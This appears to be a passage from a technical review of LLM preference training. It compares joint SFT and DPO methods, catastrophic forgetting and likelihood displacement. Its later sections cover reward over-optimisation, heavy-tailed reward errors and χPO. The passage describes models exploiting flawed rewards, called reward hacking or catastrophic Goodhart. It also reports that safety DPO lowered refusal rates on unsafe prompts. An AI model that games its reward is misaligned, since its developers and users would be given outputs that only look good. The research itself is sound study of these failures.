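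MAXRIGHT trains on whichever loss is further above the best value it can reach alone, after weighting the DPO gap by λ and the SFT gap by 1 − λ. Suppose the DPO gap is 0.2 and the SFT gap is 0.5. At λ = 0.5, the weighted gaps are 0.10 for DPO and 0.25 for SFT, so the next step is an SFT step. At λ = 0.8, they are 0.16 and 0.10, so it is a DPO step. The developer first has to estimate both best values in separate runs. To save time, the main experiments compared the two losses only every ten steps. Comparing them every 1,000 steps made the model swing between the two goals, much like sequential training.

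The team trained Llama 3 8B on instructions with GPT-4's answers and on Anthropic's dialogue preferences. The sequential baseline ran SFT before DPO, the opposite of the order in the theorem. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to the dataset's chosen one on test prompts from the preference data. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Method | Win rate, λ = 0.25 | Win rate, λ = 0.5 | Win rate, λ = 0.75 | MMLU, λ = 0.25 | MMLU, λ = 0.5 | MMLU, λ = 0.75 |
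|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.19% | 65.62% | 59.38% | 73.18% | 72.80% | 72.68% |
| Mixed loss | 81.88% | 84.22% | 88.42% | 73.45% | 73.40% | 72.29% |
| ALRIGHT | 88.28% | 85.78% | 87.34% | 74.66% | 72.65% | 75.50% |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.56% | 86.09% | 83.75% | 72.35% | 73.42% | 74.24% |

The sequential runs have no λ, so their three columns show three epochs of SFT with one of DPO, two of each, and one of SFT with three of DPO.

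Every joint run beat every sequential run on win rate, by at least 16 points. The MMLU results are much less clear. Fernando and colleagues write that both alternating methods consistently beat the baselines, but ALRIGHT scored slightly below sequential training at λ = 0.5, and MAXRIGHT scored below it at λ = 0.25. ALRIGHT's score falls and then rises by nearly three points as λ increases, which looks more like noise than a trade-off.

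The win rates also need careful reading. Sequential training did badly on prompts from the stage it ran last, even though forgetting should harm the earlier stage. The sample answers suggest why. When asked what goes in a tackle box, a sequential model answered "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks. And maybe a worm." The joint models gave fuller answers in the style of the GPT-4 data. DPO on the dialogue pairs seems to have erased much of the style that SFT taught, and GPT-4 Turbo probably rated answers in that style higher.

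If so, the table shows forgetting but may exaggerate how much better the joint models are. The scores don't correct for length, and in one example the judge preferred a long, rambling answer on keeping coffee grounds fresh that suggested buying ground coffee instead of whole beans. Also, only the joint runs had a rule that let them stop early when they reached a target trade-off.

The smaller Pythia model gives clearer evidence of forgetting, because the team trained it in both orders and measured the losses directly. When DPO came first, sequential training favoured the SFT objective. Sequential models trained with SFT first had a better DPO loss than the alternating methods, but their SFT loss was no better and sometimes much worse.

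### Is forgetting uniform?

A change of goal doesn't always cause forgetting. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on one goal and then on another. It used four datasets and tried both orders. The second round used the model produced by the first as its reference model.

Accuracy here is the share of test pairs for which the gap between the chosen and rejected answers is wider after training than in the original model. A score of 50% means no overall change. The last column uses a different measure, the gap in average log-probability per token, and shows how many pairs improved on it during the second round.

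| Dataset | First goal → second goal | Accuracy on first goal after round 1 | After round 2 | Pairs that improved in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless → helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% | 47.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful → harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% | 39.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity → coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence → verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% | 43.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless → helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% | 71.8% |
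| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful → harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% | 51.3% |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions → honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 80.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty → instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% | 78.3% |

On UltraFeedback, training on the second goal improved performance on the first. Training on instruction following alone had already brought honesty accuracy to 84.3%, which suggests that the two goals largely overlap. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness was a strong, easily learned signal that remained after helpfulness training. Helpfulness was a weaker signal and dropped about ten points when harmlessness was trained second.

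Forgetting also varied across pairs. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the pairs that the model had separated most confidently lost the most. Some of this is expected, since these pairs had the most to lose. But on UltraFeedback, the pairs separated most confidently gained the most, so confidence alone doesn't determine which preferences weaken.

Measured forgetting can also depend on the metric. After coherence training, accuracy on verbosity fell by six points, but most verbosity pairs improved on average log-probability per token. This difference isn't surprising, because verbosity concerns length and the second metric averages over length.

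The team also tested whether the second goal directly conflicted with the first by comparing the gradients of the two losses. The gradients were almost perpendicular in every run, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028, which makes strong, direct conflict unlikely. But the comparison covered about 84 million parameters, and nearly any two directions in a space that large are close to perpendicular. A small but steady conflict could still add up over hundreds of steps. The experiments also used only one model, trained with LoRA.

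### Does a bigger change mean more forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose predicting forgetting from the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task's prompts. A developer can measure this during training without data from earlier tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained small networks to recognise clothing and to tell odd from even handwritten digits, then trained them further on the digits alone. Any even label counts as correct for an even digit, so there are many perfect solutions. Suppose the original network sees a 4 and gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "8" a probability of 0.1 and "9" a probability of 0.4. A network that drops "9" and keeps the other two in proportion is always right, and so is one that always answers "8". By the definition used in RLHF, the first has a KL divergence of 0.51 from the original and the second has 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues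 compute KL in the other direction, averaging over the original model's answers, but the idea is the same.

Across these networks, KL accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, and whether training used SFT or reinforcement learning made no further difference. In language models trained on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot much less than those trained with SFT at the same accuracy on the new task, even without an explicit KL penalty. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model already gives, so it tends to find a correct solution close to the original model. SFT moves the model toward its labels, even if they are far from the answers it already gives.

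SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning when its labels were chosen to give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL. This is the best evidence that the labels matter more than the algorithm. SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning forgot about as little as reinforcement learning did. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* describes the same basic contrast between ordinary SFT and reinforcement learning in models that handle images as well as text. SFT learned jigsaw puzzles quickly but erased earlier knowledge, while reinforcement learning was slower and kept it.

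Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, suggest instead that SFT overwrites what the model learned from reinforcement learning. They found that SFT changed the weights in every layer far more than reinforcement learning did. Overwriting would matter most when SFT comes after reinforcement learning, the reverse of the usual order, or when the two alternate.

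Many of the SFT changes also seemed unnecessary. Undoing a random half of the changes after training lowered average accuracy on reasoning tests from 29.3% to 28.4% for SFT, but from 35.5% to 29.9% for reinforcement learning. The small changes from reinforcement learning therefore contributed more to accuracy, and large SFT changes could damage them. The team notes that if reinforcement learning made the larger changes, the model might instead forget what it learned from SFT.

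Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the size of weight changes didn't consistently predict forgetting. The sequential DPO results are consistent with this. The second round changed the added weights by about 16% on UltraFeedback, where nothing was forgotten, but by only about 5% on HelpSteer2, where accuracy on the first goal fell. This fits the earlier approximation, in which drift depends on the direction of a weight change as well as its size. Limiting the size of SFT updates may still help on average, even if size is a poor predictor across tasks.

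KL has limits as a predictor too. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting on tasks unrelated to the new one, where drifting from the original model is unlikely to help. When two goals overlap, as on UltraFeedback, more drift can improve both. A base model also has to change a lot to become an assistant, so keeping KL as low as possible can't be the only aim.

### Comparing the remedies

MIFO alternates between reinforcement learning and short rounds of SFT. It uses SFT only on questions that the model often gets wrong, with correct solutions from a stronger model or a person, and trains only on the tokens where the model is uncertain. During SFT, it freezes the parameters that changed most in the last round of reinforcement learning, then unfreezes them for the next round. Yuan and colleagues report that MIFO achieved better reasoning scores than the previous best method with 1.5% of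 the SFT data and 20.4% of the reinforcement learning data.

*PAFT*, a 2024 method from Pentyala, Wang and colleagues, runs SFT and preference training in parallel from the same pretrained model, then merges the resulting weights. Neither run can overwrite the other, but their changes can still clash in the merge, so PAFT encourages SFT to change fewer weights. Preference training must also start from a model that has not had SFT, an approach that worked poorly in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments. Fernando and colleagues argue that in a related method, which averages separately trained models, it is unclear how the averaging weights relate to the best trade-off.

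| Remedy | Separate stages? | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing earlier data into a later stage | Yes | The earlier data |
| Mixed SFT and DPO loss | No | Both datasets and more run time |
| ALRIGHT | No | Both datasets |
| MAXRIGHT | No | Both datasets and the best value of each loss |
| PEAR | Yes | Token probabilities from the SFT data's author, or a stand-in |
| MIFO | Yes, in alternating rounds | Correct solutions to hard questions |
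| PAFT | Yes, in parallel | A way to merge the weights |

These remedies address different problems. PEAR adjusts for solutions that came from another model, but it doesn't return earlier examples to training. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT keep both kinds of examples in training throughout, but they don't adjust for preference pairs that came from another model. PEAR and MIFO also handle unfamiliar solutions in nearly opposite ways. PEAR gives them less weight because the model is unlikely to reproduce them, while MIFO deliberately uses them when the model can't solve a question alone. PEAR may therefore suit a model that can already find good solutions, while MIFO may suit one that can't.

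A developer can mix SFT examples into DPO, just as the InstructGPT team mixed pretraining updates into PPO. Unlike ORPO's SFT term, which reuses the chosen answers, examples from a separate SFT dataset would keep training the model on skills that the preference pairs don't cover.

Fernando and colleagues compare joint training with a DPO stage that has no SFT examples, so the joint methods' advantage may come from continuing to train on those examples rather than from removing the separate SFT stage. Running SFT first and then mixing some of its data into DPO would test this directly, but their experiments don't include that setup.

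## Is training with fewer stages more stable?

Researchers can measure stability by how much results vary between random seeds, how strongly they depend on the learning rate and β, whether the model collapses into repetition, and whether the chosen answers become more or less likely. None of these measures clearly favours fewer stages. The best-studied instability comes from the preference loss and appears with or without an SFT stage.

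There is little evidence on how much results vary across random seeds. Hong and colleagues report a spread of roughly 0.1 to 1.1 points around ORPO's win rates on small models, but it seems to come from sampling answers three times rather than from training three models. Li's experiments repeated each preference loss five times, but always started from an instruction-tuned model. Neither study compares the variation across seeds in one-stage training with that in two-stage training.

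### How both answers can become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Suppose a model gives the good account of the Moon landing a probability of 30% and the mediocre one 20%, with the remaining 50% spread over everything else it might write. The table shows two ways DPO could change these probabilities.

| | Before DPO | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
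|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer (chosen) | 30% | 60% | 15% |
| Mediocre answer (rejected) | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| All other answers | 50% | 32% | 83% |
| DPO loss at β = 1 | 0.693 | 0.182 | 0.182 |

The good answer starts out 1.5 times as likely as the mediocre one and ends up 7.5 times as likely in both outcomes, so the loss is the same. But in the second outcome, the model gives the good answer half as often as before. Both answers have become less likely, and answers that aren't in any pair have become more likely. SimPO's loss would also be the same in both outcomes if the two answers were equally long.

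In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call such likelihood displacement benign if the probability moves to answers about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. To find the cause, they reduced the problem to a single prompt that asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. After SFT, they trained the model with DPO to prefer one word to another, such as "No" to "Never".

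The chosen word's probability fell by at least 21 percentage points in every reported case. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3% at its lowest. This was harmless because variants such as "yes" became more likely. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

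In their explanation, a model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of a vector for the text so far and a vector for that token. Similar tokens tend to have similar vectors. For one pair of tokens, DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the first coordinate stands for negation and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, a step of (−0.5, −1) changes the score of "No" by −0.5, "Never" by −1.75 and "Yes" by +0.5. "No" rises relative to "Never", but its own score falls and that of "Yes" rises, because the step also moves away from the negation that "No" and "Never" share.

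For longer answers, Razin and colleagues used the model's internal vectors to score how similar the two answers in each pair were. They then trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs that differed in this score. The chosen answers lost more probability when the two answers were more similar, and gained probability in the least similar pairs. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the losses.

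Displacement also occurred in base models that had skipped SFT, so removing that stage doesn't prevent it. Keeping the reference model doesn't prevent it either, since displacement occurs in DPO, which has one.

### When learning to refuse makes a model comply

The most worrying result concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues had two instruction-tuned models write two answers each to unsafe prompts from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, then used DPO to teach each model to prefer refusals. Both models already refused most of the prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. In those pairs, a reward model picked the better refusal, and DPO taught the model to prefer it to the other, much like training it to prefer "No" to "Never".

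On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The models had written these pairs themselves, so using on-policy data did not prevent the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term to the loss also raised it, but by less.

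### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another way training can shift probability to the wrong tokens. It comes from the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. A training step that lowers one token's probability also raises the score of every other token in proportion to its own current probability. The table shows one such step, with a step size of 1, for a choice between four tokens.

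| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70.8% | 45.4% |
| B | 25% | 20.8% | 36.2% |
| C | 10% | 7.2% | 12.5% |
| D | 5% | 1.3% | 5.9% |

Pushing down the likely token A spreads its lost probability over the other tokens. But when training pushes down the unlikely token D, B and C also fall and only A gains, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. This effect is strongest when the rejected answer is already unlikely, as it often is when another model wrote it.

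The example leaves out the push on the chosen answer. If C were the chosen token at the same position, the two pushes would cancel for A and B, and only the scores of C and D would change. Squeezing therefore matters more after the two answers diverge, because each position then gets only one of the pushes.

To test this, Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and tracked many kinds of answer, including rephrasings of the chosen one. Every kind became less likely, but the total log-probability of the tokens that the model ranked first at each position rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers only from −130 to −90. Running SFT for longer before DPO made the chosen answers' fall in probability worse, so a separate SFT stage carries a measured risk.

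Ren and Sutherland suggest that sharper peaks could also explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training. Meng and colleagues observed repetition more directly when they removed length normalisation from SimPO. The model's answers were longer and repetitive, and its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. The number of stages stayed the same, so the drop came from how the loss scored answers.

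Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO pushes them down. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than the ordinary one. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. The remedy needs two stages, because a merged loss pushes the rejected answers down from the first step.

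### What later work has found

Updates on one pair can affect answers to other prompts. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single DPO step on one pair raised the probability of the chosen answer and lowered that of the rejected one, as intended, but it also raised the probability of answers with a similar meaning. The paper suggests that this spillover may cause displacement when training combines many pairs.

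*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to outlier tokens whose probabilities drop sharply. This fits the extreme changes in single tokens that Liu and colleagues saw at low β. Adding a penalty aimed at these tokens kept the chosen answers about as likely as they were before DPO.

Another approach is to weaken the push on rejected answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds that in models that handle images as well as text, squeezing comes from rejected answers that are already easy to dismiss, because DPO's weighting doesn't shrink their gradient enough. But removing the push altogether might hurt generalisation. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that the push has no clear effect on familiar data but shapes behaviour on unfamiliar data later in training, and suggests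 that it may help DPO generalise better than SFT.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead replaces the KL divergence from which DPO is derived. It proves a condition that any replacement must meet to resist displacement, and tests one loss that meets it. That loss was competitive with DPO, reduced displacement and degraded less during long training. Meeting the condition may not be enough to resist displacement, and the theory covers only the ideal end point of training.

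### What an SFT term adds, and what it costs

An SFT term on the chosen answer directly counters displacement. In the Moon example, DPO's loss is the same for both outcomes, but the SFT loss is 0.51 when the good answer rises to 60% and 1.90 when it falls to 15%. Any positive weight on the SFT term therefore gives the 60% outcome a lower total loss.

ORPO and CPO include this term, but a developer can also add it to DPO after a separate SFT stage. Meta did this for Llama 3 in 2024, giving the term a weight of 0.2. So this protection doesn't require merging the stages. The protection is also limited. When Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with ORPO at λ = 1, the chosen answers still lost probability.

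Displacement should do the most harm in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* points out that a math problem has only a few correct answers, so lost probability is likely to go to wrong ones. The two answers in a pair can also be nearly identical, as with "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5". Meng and colleagues compared several losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using preference pairs the model had generated. KTO is related to DPO but doesn't need pairs, and RRHF is an older ranking loss.

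| Loss | SFT term? | GSM8K (school mathematics) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 68.7% | 26.0% |
| CPO | Yes | 67.8% | 34.1% |
| ORPO | Yes | 66.7% | 38.1% |
| KTO | No | 66.4% | 34.1% |
| SimPO with SFT term | Yes | 64.1% | 41.4% |
| RRHF | Yes | 58.7% | 37.9% |
| SimPO | No | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| DPO | No | 54.5% | 48.2% |

Adding the SFT term to SimPO recovered about eight of the 13 points it had lost in mathematics, but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score by 12 points. That is a large loss if the aim is answers that people like. Meng and colleagues report only one version of the term, so a smaller weight might lower the score less. The 12-point drop is consistent with the controlled comparison, in which ORPO kept its SFT term after a separate SFT stage and scored only 13.4% on AlpacaEval 2.

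Meng and colleagues conclude that losses with an SFT component preserve mathematical ability. The table supports this only as a tendency, since RRHF lost ten points despite having an SFT component and KTO lost about two without one. In an earlier experiment on Mistral 7B, RRHF cut the GSM8K score from 28.1% to 4.8%.

λ involves a similar trade-off within ORPO. With Mistral 7B, Hong and colleagues found that λ = 1 gave worse results than 0.1 on mathematics, reasoning and extracting information, but better ones on the humanities and role-play. A developer who wants both has to compromise.

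### Sensitivity to the learning rate, β and the margin

After Meng and colleagues released their SimPO models, users reported that the Llama versions had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge. The team retrained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with lower learning rates. The GSM8K figures here don't match those above because they come from a different test procedure.

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
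|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by nine points but lowered the mathematics score by nearly 20. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have chosen the most damaging rate. On Gemma 2 9B, changing the learning rate made little difference, so sensitivity to it also depends on the starting model.

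Advice on SimPO's β has changed too. Meng and colleagues first recommended 2 to 2.5, then used 10 with better preference data. *RePO* (2025) tried 1, 3, 5 and 10 with the margin γ fixed, and found that SimPO's performance improved as β rose, then levelled off. RePO's own loss is the limit of SimPO as β grows, so it has no β to tune, but its results were highly sensitive to γ.

*ξ-DPO* (2026) explains that β is hard to set because raising it strengthens updates on some pairs and weakens them on others. If we ignore the margin, raising β from 5 to 10 cuts the update's weight from 0.38 to 0.07 for a pair whose chosen answer leads by 0.5 in average log-probability. If the rejected answer leads by 0.5 instead, the weight rises from 4.6 to 9.9. The best value therefore depends on how many pairs the model already ranks correctly.

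Dropping the reference model doesn't reduce this tuning, and SimPO's margin adds to it. Pan and colleagues tried seven values of β for DPO, from 0.005 to 1, but 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists a wider range for SimPO, with β from 2 to 8 and γ from 0.3 to 1.6. Some newer methods adjust β automatically for each pair or batch, but usually add a setting of their own. *SimPER* (2025) removes every setting except the learning rate, but still searches over four values for it.

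The evidence on ORPO is weaker, partly because the controlled comparison may not have tested high enough values of λ and the learning rate for the one-stage version.

### Two goals in one run

One practical advantage of a single run is that a developer doesn't have to decide when SFT has gone far enough or which checkpoint to pass on. These decisions can go wrong, as the effect of long SFT on DPO shows. But the experiments described here don't test whether merging makes the whole process more reliable.

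A single run also needs one learning rate for both goals, but the published rates for the two are usually far apart. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of models that agree too readily with users, gives a recent example.

| Experiments | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 10 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
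| Meng and colleagues | 20 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.3 to 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.3 to 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| *Sycophantic Agreement* | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |

Meng and colleagues used a learning rate for SFT at least 20 times as high as any they tried for preference training. ORPO's usual rate is close to an SFT rate, which makes sense because the SFT term supplies most of its gradient at low λ. None of these experiments isolates the effect of using one rate for both objectives, so it is still unclear whether this compromise makes the final model worse.

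The table also gives reason to doubt two earlier comparisons. Hong and colleagues ran DPO for up to three epochs at five times the highest learning rate that Meng and colleagues tried, which may help explain why their two-stage baselines did so badly. Meng and colleagues never tried ORPO above an eighth of its usual rate, so they may have underestimated ORPO.

Balancing the two terms with one weight can also be difficult. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) combined a DPO loss on whole answers with a reinforcement learning loss on single tokens. The two gradients often differed greatly in size, so the weight between them needed exhaustive tuning. ORPO should have less of this problem because both of its terms average over tokens.

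A merged run also leaves no SFT checkpoint, because the preference data will already have shaped any copy saved along the way. When users complained about SimPO's Llama models, Meng and colleagues could return to the instruction-tuned model and repeat only the preference stage. After a merged run, a developer would have to start again from the base model to make the same repair.

The missing checkpoint also makes displacement harder to detect. The usual test compares the chosen answers' probability before and after preference training. In a run from a base model, that probability will usually rise as the model learns to answer at all, even if it ends up lower than it would after SFT alone, so the developer needs a separate SFT run for comparison. Hong and colleagues had one for OPT-350M, and ORPO at λ = 1 left the chosen answers about as likely as SFT alone did.

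## Does removing the KL penalty lead to reward hacking?

Unlike displacement, which can happen even when every preference label is right, reward hacking requires a faulty reward. The argument for the KL penalty is that a reward model is reliable only near its training data. The SFT model typically wrote most of the answers in that data, so a model that stays close to the SFT model should get few misleading scores.

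The evidence supports only part of this argument. When the reward is imperfect, something has to limit how hard the model optimises it. The KL penalty is one such limit, but it can fail, and other limits sometimes work in its place.

### Over-optimisation curves

Measuring true quality with human ratings throughout many training runs is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised an SFT model against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

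As training went on, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. This pattern is called over-optimisation. The gold score followed simple curves in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two curves. The first curve is for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The team proposed this curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the scores for n up to 60,000.

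The second curve, for reinforcement learning, peaks where log d equals a/b − 1 and returns to zero where log d equals a/b. Between those points, d grows by a factor of e, so KL grows by a factor of about 7.4. If the curve holds that far, a run that reaches 7.4 times the KL of its best checkpoint will have lost all its gains.

Larger proxy reward models and more labels reduced over-optimisation, so a KL limit that is safe for one reward model may be too loose for another. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how the KL limit should depend on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

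Even on familiar answers, a reward model is only partly reliable. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is noise. This kind of error makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, the danger the KL penalty is meant to address.

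"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found little benefit from the KL penalty. Its main reinforcement learning runs used no penalty. In a separate experiment with several penalty strengths, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. At a given distance, a penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping early.

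Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and they tested only one size of model and one size of proxy. PPO also limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the model, and that limit stayed in place throughout.

If the penalty does work like early stopping, removing it causes harm only when training continues past the peak in quality. That peak is hard to find because the proxy score keeps rising after it. A developer needs human ratings or some other independent measure of quality to choose a stopping point, but choosing β well requires the same information.

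Developers can also improve the reward model as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues consider splitting the same total distance into k rounds and training a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. They calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, this would raise the final gold score by b·d·log k, which is an argument for more stages rather than fewer.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

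DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes reward hacking less likely, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar method with a different loss. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

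All three methods over-optimised, with win rates rising and then declining as β fell and the models moved further from the reference. With weak penalties, the largest models did best after about a quarter of an epoch and then got worse, while the smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was least affected, showing little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters.

The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also described these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL did about as well, so the similarity to reinforcement learning is in the rise and fall rather than in an exact formula.

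The problem was hard to detect from the training statistics because, for models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate. Penalising long answers didn't solve the problem, so the models were exploiting more than the judges' preference for long answers.

The proposed cause is that DPO's anchor doesn't constrain the model outside the dataset. To show that this isn't specific to language models, the team trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences. After SFT on the preferred sequence, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

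These experiments show that removing the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. All three losses include a reference model, so the experiments don't test what happens without one. The best evidence on that is still Liu, Liu and Cohan's test of DPO without its reference model, which produced a lower score and longer answers. Those results look like over-optimisation but could have other causes.

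### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A KL penalty limits only average drift, so a model can still occasionally write something very unusual. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that such a model can earn an unlimited reward if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose a model's answers become more likely to score above some threshold t, with the probability rising to 10/t. This adds at least about ten points to the model's average reward. The table shows the resulting KL divergence from the reference model for two reward distributions under that reference model. The probability of a score above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed distribution and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed one.

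| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

As the threshold rises, the KL divergence needed for the same gain approaches zero with the heavy tail but stays near ten with the light tail. The earlier formula for the optimum fails in the heavy-tailed case because Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) under the reference, is infinite however large β is.

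If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward, the model's answers may be no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Their theorem requires true quality to be light-tailed, meaning that answers of enormous real value are too rare to explain the high reward.

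The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the result of an actual run depends on how training proceeds. The problem also requires a reward with no effective upper limit, so a developer can rule it out by capping the reward. But capping causes a different problem when extreme values are real. For example, capped rewards would give a stock-trading system no incentive to avoid very large losses.

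The reward models tested didn't appear to have heavy tails. Starling, a seven-billion-parameter model, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring text found one answer that scored about 1.9 points above average, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing that answer 1% of the time would raise the average score by 0.02 points and require a KL divergence of about 13.

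However, light tails alone don't make the penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens. Gao and colleagues observed the opposite, probably because errors depend on true quality.

For example, suppose the reward is exact for very good and very bad answers but has large errors for mediocre ones. The highest-scoring answers would then mostly be mediocre ones with large positive errors, even though no tail is heavy. Measuring a reward model's tails would therefore not reveal this problem.

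### The case for a chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is the wrong measure of distance for data with gaps. They prefer the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average of

$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

over the model's own answers, where KL averages the logarithm of ρ. An answer that becomes 1,000 times as likely contributes 1,000 to the first average but only 6.9 to the second.

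This average limits the reward model's average error on the new model's answers, and KL gives no comparable guarantee. Suppose the reward model has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.1 on the reference's answers. If the average of ρ is 4, the reward model's average error on the new model's answers is at most 0.1 × √4, or 0.2.

χPO changes one line of DPO, scoring an answer by ρ + log ρ instead of log ρ, where ρ is the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. This corresponds to penalising both KL and χ² divergence. If rewards range from 0 to R and the penalty has weight β, the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone can make an answer up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. With both penalties, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β.

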